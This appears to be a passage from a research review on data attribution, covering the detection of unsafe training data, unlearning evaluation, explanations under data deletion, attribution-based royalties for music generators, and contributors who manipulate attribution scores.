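Once a developer suspects a training stage, they need to find the harmful examples in it. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, propose using attribution instead of a moderation classifier, which needs its own training and covers only fixed categories of harm. The newest version, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, compares each training text with a small set of known unsafe examples, using gradients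 or the model's internal representations. It also reduces the noise from neutral words, which appear in safe and unsafe text alike. The method beat leading detectors, most of them moderation classifiers, at finding gender bias and jailbreak data (text that teaches a model to ignore its safety rules), although in the first version Pan and colleagues found that the classifier WildGuard did better on one test set, XSTest. Jiao and colleagues found some further support for attribution when they removed the 30 examples that each detector ranked as most unsafe and retrained the model. In the easier setting, where the harmless data contained no safe refusals, removing the examples chosen by LESS, a gradient method, improved safety more than removing those chosen by WildGuard. WildGuard had been the better detector on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so the texts that look most unsafe may not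 be the ones that change a model most.

Other researchers have since taken a similar approach. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) traces harmful outputs through internal representations, on the grounds that parameter gradients are noisy and require heavy computation. In *Concept Influence*, the research organisation FAR.AI fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on data such as bad medical advice and insecure code, then tried to make it less malicious by removing the most influential examples. FAR.AI's concept-based method worked best on all four datasets, and approximations that needed less computation often matched influence functions.

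### When one person's deletion changes another's advice

Removing data can also be a legal duty. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data, with some exceptions, and the organisation may then have to update models trained on it. In *Towards Bridging the Gaps*, Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju (2023) consider how these updates affect the right to an explanation of an automated decision, which they also trace to the GDPR.

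Suppose a bank uses a model to reject a loan applicant, then tells the applicant that earning $5,000 more would be enough. While the applicant works towards that salary, other customers have their records deleted and the bank updates its model. When the applicant reapplies with the higher salary, the bank uses the new model and rejects them again. Pawelczyk, Leemann and colleagues identified this conflict in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) and studied how far such advice can fail. Krishna and colleagues later proposed a remedy, ROCERF.

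Standard advice of this kind is the smallest change to the applicant's details that turns a refusal into an approval. ROCERF looks for the smallest change that would still lead to approval after any *k* of the *n* training records are deleted. Checking this directly is impractical because there are about 8 trillion ways to delete five records from 1,000, and each would require training a new model.

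Influence functions make it possible to check the advice without retraining trillions of models. For a proposed set of details, the method estimates how much deleting each of the *n* records would raise or lower the model's score. In a first-order estimate these effects add up, so sorting them finds the worst deletion, which is the *k* records whose removal lowers the score most. If the score stays above the approval threshold after subtracting their combined effect, the advice should also hold for every other deletion of *k* records.

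For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, Krishna and colleagues prove that a suitable safety margin keeps the advice valid after any *k* deletions, if a solution exists. The extra change asked of the applicant is at most proportional to *k*/*n*, so it is small when few records are deleted from a large dataset. They extend the result to some non-linear models but concede that neural networks may not meet the assumptions.

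They tested ROCERF on credit, income and bail data, deleting 0.5 to 5 per cent of the records at random and retraining 100 times for each setting. With logistic regression, all of the advice stayed valid in almost every setting. The recommended changes were 65 per cent larger than those in standard advice on the credit data, and 10 to 12 per cent larger on the others. With neural networks, the changes were about two to four times as large, and the results were less consistent. ROCERF was clearly the most reliable method on the bail data and about as reliable as a rival method on the income data. The credit test included only 27 refused applicants, too few to show much.

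The remedy sets the refused applicant a higher target to allow for other people's deletions. For a linear model trained on plenty of data, the increase is small and ROCERF looks practical. For a neural network, a bank could instead promise to honour its original advice for a fixed period, which would not raise the applicant's target.

Deletion can also make a model less accurate for a minority group if its members ask for deletion more often than others, because the remaining data represent them less well. In *Fair Machine Unlearning*, Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2023) aim to remove data while limiting disparities between groups.

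### Testing unlearning as a game

Full retraining is too expensive to repeat for every deletion request. Developers can use approximate unlearning methods instead, but they then need to know how much of the deleted data's influence remains. A common test is a membership inference attack, a program that examines a model to predict whether a given record was in its training data. Because these attacks make mistakes, a model fully retrained without the deleted records can score worse than one that retains some of their influence.

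Tu, Hu and Ma (2025), in *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, correct for these mistakes by borrowing a type of game from cryptography. The developer splits a dataset into a retain set, a forget set and a test set, making the forget and test sets equal in size. The developer then trains a model on the retain and forget sets and applies the unlearning method to the forget set. An adversary receives the model and records from either the forget set or the test set, and has to guess which set they came from. The adversary's advantage is the difference between how often it answers "test set" when the records come from the test set and how often it gives that answer when they come from the forget set, averaged over all possible splits of the data. The quality of the unlearning method is 1 minus the largest advantage that any efficient adversary can achieve.

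Full retraining always scores exactly 1, whatever the attack. A model retrained on the retain set was trained on neither group A nor group B, but suppose an attack wrongly identifies 70 per cent of A's images as training data and only 50 per cent of B's, because A's are easier to classify. With A as the forget set, the attack appears to have a 20-point advantage. With the groups swapped, the advantage is minus 20 points, so the average is zero. Trying every division would take far too long, so the practical version, the SWAP test, uses one random division and the same division with the groups swapped. Two unrelated random divisions would not be enough, since some adversary could then get a perfect score even against full retraining.

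An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024), gives detailed results for an image classifier that had to forget 10 per cent of its training data. Retraining scored 0.993. The best approximate method, selective synaptic dampening, which weakens the parameters most important to the forgotten data, scored 0.888. Leaving the model unchanged scored 0.587, and two methods that change only the network's final layer scored slightly less (0.574 and 0.576).

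The team also trained models with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single record. A larger value of the parameter ε allows more influence. At ε = 50, a conventional score based on the attack's accuracy ranked retraining below four approximate methods, whereas the new score ranked it first. Scores for the approximate methods fell as ε rose, which Tu and colleagues present as support for a theorem that links the two. But the theorem guarantees a score above zero only when ε is less than about 1.1, and the smallest value in the experiment was 50, so the theorem doesn't explain the trend.

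The ranking of methods was also less stable than the paper suggests. Fisher forgetting scored below another method, SalUn, at ε = 50 (0.973 versus 0.979) but above it without differential privacy (0.709 versus 0.689). The large gaps, such as selective synaptic dampening's lead, held throughout, so the test seems better at separating good methods from poor ones than at ranking similar ones.

The score of 0.587 for doing nothing shows another weakness. A perfect adversary would have brought it close to zero, but the experiment's attacks judge one record at a time and often miss. A high score means only that the available attacks failed, and a better attack could lower it. A low score is firmer evidence because an attack has found traces of the data.

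The game tests an unlearning method on data the developer controls, but it doesn't show whether a company has carried out a particular person's deletion request. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2025) cites evidence that a user cannot confirm deletion by inspecting the model's parameters alone, and gives a cryptographic definition of unlearning that users can audit. Even with a valid proof about one model, a company could keep a copy of the data or the old model, so enforcing deletion will also require inspecting what the company stores.

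## Paying creators by attribution: economic models and manipulation tests

Some creators want developers to delete their work from a model, while others would leave it there in return for payment. *Computational Copyright*, which the group first posted in 2023 and revised in late 2025, argues for a recurring royalty over the main alternatives, blocking and one-time licences. A developer can try to block a music generator from producing anything close to a protected song, but users often get around such blocks, and strict filtering makes the generator worse. Creators also still earn nothing. A one-time licence is simple and pays them, but the fee stays the same however much the generator later earns.

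The proposal, Generative Content ID, borrows from YouTube's Content ID, which detects songs in uploaded videos and lets rights holders claim the revenue instead of demanding removal. Most rights holders who have that choice take the revenue. A generated song contains no existing recording to detect, so the platform would instead score each training piece's influence on the song and weight the scores by how much people use it. Payments would come from a pool of the platform's subscription, advertising and licence income. Suppose a song earns $100 for rights holders and only two training pieces influenced it, with scores of 3 and 1. Under a proportional split, their owners would receive $75 and $25.

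The score estimates how much the log-likelihood of the generated song would fall under leave-one-out retraining. The log-likelihood of a passage is the sum of the log-likelihoods of its notes, and the passage's score is likewise the sum of its notes' scores. A platform could therefore pay for a short excerpt by the same method as for a whole song.

### Influence and resemblance

The team tested the idea on two models that generate music as notes rather than audio. They trained one on 5,000 excerpts of mostly classical piano music and fine-tuned the other on 28,000 excerpts of pop melodies and chords, a setup similar to that of the songwriting tool Hookpad Aria. They checked the scores by retraining on random subsets of the data, as in the *dattri* benchmark. LoGra, a compressed form of the influence function, did best, with rank correlations of 0.354 on the piano music and 0.410 on the pop,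 compared with 0.301 and 0.366 for TRAK.

*Computational Copyright* concludes that attribution is a viable substitute for retraining. The attribution scores carry information, since random scores had correlations below 0.01. But a correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about 17 per cent of the variation in the ranks, so payments based on these scores could often go to the wrong people.

Copyright disputes usually depend on resemblance, so the team also tested three automatic measures of musical similarity. On the pop data, their correlations with the retraining results were only 0.014 to 0.068. The most influential training pieces resembled the generated music more than average, but so did some pieces with strongly negative influence, which made the music less likely. Human listeners' ratings showed a similar pattern. The team also found "hidden influencers", pieces that sound unlike a generated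 song but have high influence scores. When the team removed these and retrained, the generated music became significantly less likely, so a royalty based on resemblance alone would underpay their owners.

Similarity is somewhat more useful than the near-zero correlations suggest. The test adds up the scores of every piece in a removed subset, so a measure that picks out only the few most influential pieces will do badly. Such a measure may be enough for an infringement case, which usually concerns one or two close matches, but it is not enough for dividing a platform's revenue among thousands of people.

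### How the payment rule shapes incomes

The same paper simulates royalties for 500 generated pop songs. For each song, the platform pays only for the *K* most influential of the 28,000 training excerpts. The simulation tries three ways of splitting the money: equally, in proportion to the influence scores, and by rank, with half as much paid for second place as for first. The table gives the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and close to 1 when a few earn everything. The last row shows the calculated result if the platform chose the *K* excerpts at random, and is not from the paper.

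| Payment rule | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.983 | 0.864 | 0.466 | 0.262 |
| Proportional to score | 0.983 | 0.876 | 0.513 | 0.311 |
| Weighted by rank | 0.983 | 0.914 | 0.704 | 0.563 |
| Equal split, random excerpts | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

The payment rule makes a large difference, as the paper says, but much of the fall in inequality comes simply from paying more excerpts per song. With *K* = 1, payments for 500 songs can reach at most 500 of the 28,000 excerpts, so the Gini coefficient cannot go below 0.98 whatever the scores are. Equality is also a poor sign that money is reaching the right people, because random payments are the most equal. The simulation counts excerpts rather than creators, so a songwriter with hundreds of excerpts could receive far more than these figures indicate.

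The creators of a few training items may also be paid for almost every generated song. In *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several attribution methods on music generators fine-tuned on 30,000 ten-second segments. With every method, part of the scores was common to all the generated outputs. They propose splitting each score into a global part, a part shared by a group of similar outputs, and a part specific to one output. For example, if a segment scores 5 on one song, 4 on average in that song's group and 3 on average overall, the three parts are 3, 1 and 1. A platform could pay a fixed fee for the global part and royalties for the rest.

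This problem seems milder in the pop simulation. With *K* = 1, the top 1 per cent of excerpts received 59.6 per cent of the payments, so no excerpt can have ranked first for more than 19 of the 500 songs. The size of the global part probably depends on the model and the attribution method.

### A contract that allows for noise

Generative Content ID pays on the scores as if they were accurate. *What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026), by a team from Carnegie Mellon, Michigan and Illinois, presents a contract that accounts for errors in the scores. (The lead author is not the Zhang who led the work on training stages.) The contract also pays for whole catalogues instead of single songs, since a catalogue normally has one payee. Each creator receives a fixed fee plus a royalty, which is a rate multiplied by the revenue that the scores credit to the catalogue.

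The rate depends on informativeness, defined as

I = Cov(â, a*) / Var(â)

where *â* is the measured score and *a** is the true contribution. This is the slope of a regression of the true contribution on the score, or how much the true contribution rises on average when the score rises by one unit. If the score is the truth plus independent noise, *I* equals SNR/(1 + SNR). The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, is the variance of the true contribution divided by the variance of the noise.

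The benchmark royalty rate is *I*/α, limited to between 0 and 1, where α measures how much the creator dislikes unpredictable income. For a creator with α = 2, a signal-to-noise ratio of 4 gives *I* = 0.8 and a rate of 0.4, so the creator receives 40 cents of each credited dollar. A ratio of 0.25 gives *I* = 0.2 and a rate of 0.1. The fixed fee adjusts so that the creator is just willing to sign.

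Zhang and colleagues prove that a platform that cared only about profit would offer a fixed fee with no royalty instead of this contract, because a creator who dislikes risk has to be paid extra to accept an uncertain income. Suppose a creator with α = 2 would accept a certain $10,000, and the credited revenue has a standard deviation of $2,000. Measured in thousands of dollars, the extra payment for a royalty rate of 0.4 is (α/2) × 0.4² × 2² = 0.64. The platform would have to pay $10,640 on average for a catalogue it could have had for a fixed fee of $10,000.

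This holds even if attribution is perfect, so accuracy alone never justifies a royalty in the basic model. The benchmark rate comes from a further aim that payments should rise and fall with true contributions. A regulator, an auditor or the platform itself might want this for fairness. The aim has a weight of one in the formula, and doubling that weight would double the rate, up to the limit of 1. The benchmark is therefore more useful for showing which creators suit royalties than for setting an exact rate.

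Another reason to pay royalties is to encourage effort. In an extension of the model, creators choose how much effort to put in, and a royalty encourages more of it until the added risk outweighs the reward. For three example creators with α = 2, the best rate for encouraging effort was about 0.98, whereas the benchmark gave at most 0.378. This argument applies to future music, but not to recordings already in a catalogue.

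### Measuring the noise

To measure informativeness in real models, the team fine-tuned Stable Audio Open, an audio generator, on 475 tracks from 22 artists. They then trained 22 more versions, each without one artist's catalogue, and measured how much worse each version fitted 200 clips generated by the full model. They compared these changes with the scores from two attribution methods, EKFAC and D-TRAK.

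| Measure | EKFAC | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation across artists | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| Average ordinary (Pearson) correlation | 0.188 | 0.177 |
| Typical size of score relative to true effect | 7,966 | 5.25 |
| Artists whose scores moved in the wrong direction | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Artists with a signal-to-noise ratio above 1 | 0 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

The two methods rank artists about equally well, but the typical sizes of their scores differ by a factor of about 1,500. A platform could rescale the scores, but to find the right scale it would need true effects from at least some retrained models.

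Even after rescaling, the median signal-to-noise ratio was about 0.05. With risk aversion α = 2, this gives a royalty of about 2.4 cents per credited dollar, so the contract is almost entirely a fixed fee. No artist qualified for a mainly royalty-based contract at α = 2, though one classical catalogue did under D-TRAK when α was 1 or less. Closing half the gap to perfect attribution would require a signal-to-noise ratio 25 to 40 times higher.

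A second test used the same pop dataset and model family as *Computational Copyright*, with 100 artists and 500 generated pieces per model. No artist qualified for royalties under LoGra or TRAK, although LoGra was clearly better than TRAK.

The true effects in these tests may be noisy too. Removing a catalogue made the fit worse in 97.6 per cent of the audio comparisons, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the measurements are sound. But the full model generated the clips, so almost any other model would probably fit them slightly worse. A comparison with a second model trained from scratch on all 22 catalogues would have shown how much of the change came from the removal.

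These results are much less encouraging than the correlations of up to 0.41 in the earlier paper, which shares four authors with this one. The earlier test measured whether scores, added up over random groups of excerpts, predict the effect of removing those groups. The later test measured whether the scores distinguish one artist's contribution from another's, and whether their sizes are right. A royalty system has to do both of these things, so the later result is the better guide to whether platforms are ready to pay this way.

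The paper also argues that competition leads to too little investment in attribution. If several platforms bid for a catalogue, one with less accurate attribution gains nothing from improving until it overtakes the leader. However, the proof in the appendix shows that total welfare doesn't change while the platform catches up, because the creator gains from a better offer exactly what the leader loses. The result therefore explains why a trailing platform might not invest in improving, but it does not show that society loses from that decision.

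### Contributors who manipulate the scores

Paying people based on a score gives them a reason to manipulate it. Zhang and colleagues show that creators who report their own scores always gain by understating how much the scores vary, because this lowers their risk without changing their average payment. No fee-plus-royalty contract can remove this incentive. A statistical test can detect a 30 per cent reduction in the spread of scores, but it needs about 50 payment periods, or more than four years if payments are monthly. The obvious solution is for the platform or an independent auditor to calculate the scores.

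Contributors can still change the data they supply. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang and colleagues studied a contributor who makes small changes to real data before submitting it. The payment rule split the payment for each output equally among the 100 most influential items. When the attacker knew the general kind of data and the training method but had no access to the model, its share of the payments rose to between 2.1 and 4.6 times what unaltered data would have earned. When the attacker could only query an earlier version of the model, its share rose to between 1.9 and 6.4 times that level. The abstract describes these results as inflation "by" at least 200 per cent and by 185 to 643 per cent, but the tables show that the percentages are ratios, so 200 per cent means double.

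In the worst case, a contributor with about 1 per cent of the training data raised its share of the payments from 1 per cent to 6.3 per cent. Neither attacker could see other people's data or the attribution scores. Both relied on the developer updating the model regularly and keeping most of the old data, which is common in practice. The attacks were tested on image classifiers and one small text model, so the size of the risk for music generators is unknown.

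Later defences deal with parts of the problem. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) considers owners who submit data under several names. Suppose owners A and B have data worth $1 together and nothing apart. Data Shapley gives each owner 50 cents. If A splits its data between two names, and the data is worth nothing unless all three parts are present, each name receives a third of the dollar and A collects about 67 cents. Burnat and Davidson prove that no rule can both pay each submitted name its exact Shapley value and prevent such gains.

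Their defence groups copies and near-copies together and pays each group once. In tests on artificial data, this cut the manipulator's payment from 1.74 times the honest amount to 0.96 times. The defence cannot detect an owner who divides dissimilar recordings between two companies. Detecting that would require identity or ownership checks. The defence also doesn't directly address the attacks described by Wang and colleagues, in which one contributor alters its data and needs no copies or false names.

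*ANML* (2026) suggests giving more weight to data from verified contributors with good track records. This would make cheating riskier, but it could disadvantage new artists. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) reports that participants in shared training can manipulate attribution without harming the model, so watching for a drop in the model's quality is not enough to catch cheating.

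### Attribution decay

Better scores and honest contributors would not help if individual creators had no measurable influence on a generated work. A Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study, *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, 2026), found that such works become more common as training sets grow. Dai and Gifford call this attribution decay.

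They avoided retraining by using a method they had introduced two years earlier in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024). The method builds an image generator from several components, trains each on a different part of the data and averages their predictions. Suppose there are four components and each image goes to a different pair of them. To remove an image that went to components 1 and 2, the researchers delete those two components. Every other image went to a different pair, so at least one component trained on it remains. With 20 components, there are 184,756 ways to choose ten, enough to give each of the 162,770 images in the largest dataset its own combination. In MIT's *When AI art has no author*, Gifford describes this as the first exact method for large-scale deletion.

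Dai and Gifford generated an image, removed one unit of training data, and generated the image again from the same random noise. They repeated this for every unit and recorded the largest change. Across 24 generators trained on 256 to 162,770 images, the largest change tended to shrink as the dataset grew. The same was true when each unit was every picture of one person or every work by one artist. With a generator trained on 1,336 artworks, removing all of Robert Campin's paintings changed one image substantially. With 50,000 artworks, removing all of Thomas Jones's paintings left another image largely unchanged, even though one of them was its closest match in the training set.

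Averaging several components might make images unusually stable, so the researchers also retrained ordinary generators, leaving out one training image at a time. The effect persisted, although these generators had at most 1,024 training images.

Dai and Gifford look at whether the image changes, whereas the group's Generative Content ID estimates the change in the likelihood of a fixed piece of music. Removing a song could make a generated piece slightly less likely without noticeably changing what the generator produces from the same random noise. Small effects could also add up over the millions of songs a platform generates in a month. Attribution decay therefore does not prove that the group's scores are meaningless. But noise hides smaller effects more easily, and when it does, the contract model's recommendation is a fixed fee.

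Paying by catalogue only partly answers the objection. An artist's complete works are a kind of catalogue, and Dai and Gifford found decay there too, although they tested this on only two of their 24 generators. They also divided a set of digit images into 96 groups and removed one group at a time, so that the share of data removed stayed the same as the dataset grew. The effect of removing a group still shrank. But those groups were random and therefore much alike, whereas a record label with a distinctive sound might be harder to replace. Dai and Gifford say attribution might still work for units larger than a single artist.

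They suspect the cause is redundancy, meaning that a model can learn the same things from many training images and so can do without any one of them. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) supports this indirectly, since removing a whole group of highly scored images and retraining did change the generated image. If redundancy is the cause, removing near-duplicates before training might make attribution easier.

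Redundancy could also help developers contest infringement claims. Dai and Gifford suggest that a developer might argue that a generated work did not draw on a particular original because it cannot be attributed to that original. As Dai told Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is". The argument seems weak if records show that the developer trained on the work, and it does not address a claim that the copying happened during training.

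Redundancy creates the same problem for payment as it did for the two websites with the same false claim, but on a larger scale. If a generator learns the same style from a hundred catalogues, removing any one of them may change almost nothing. Data Shapley would divide the value among them, but it takes less computation to pay their owners as a group and let them agree on how to share the money.
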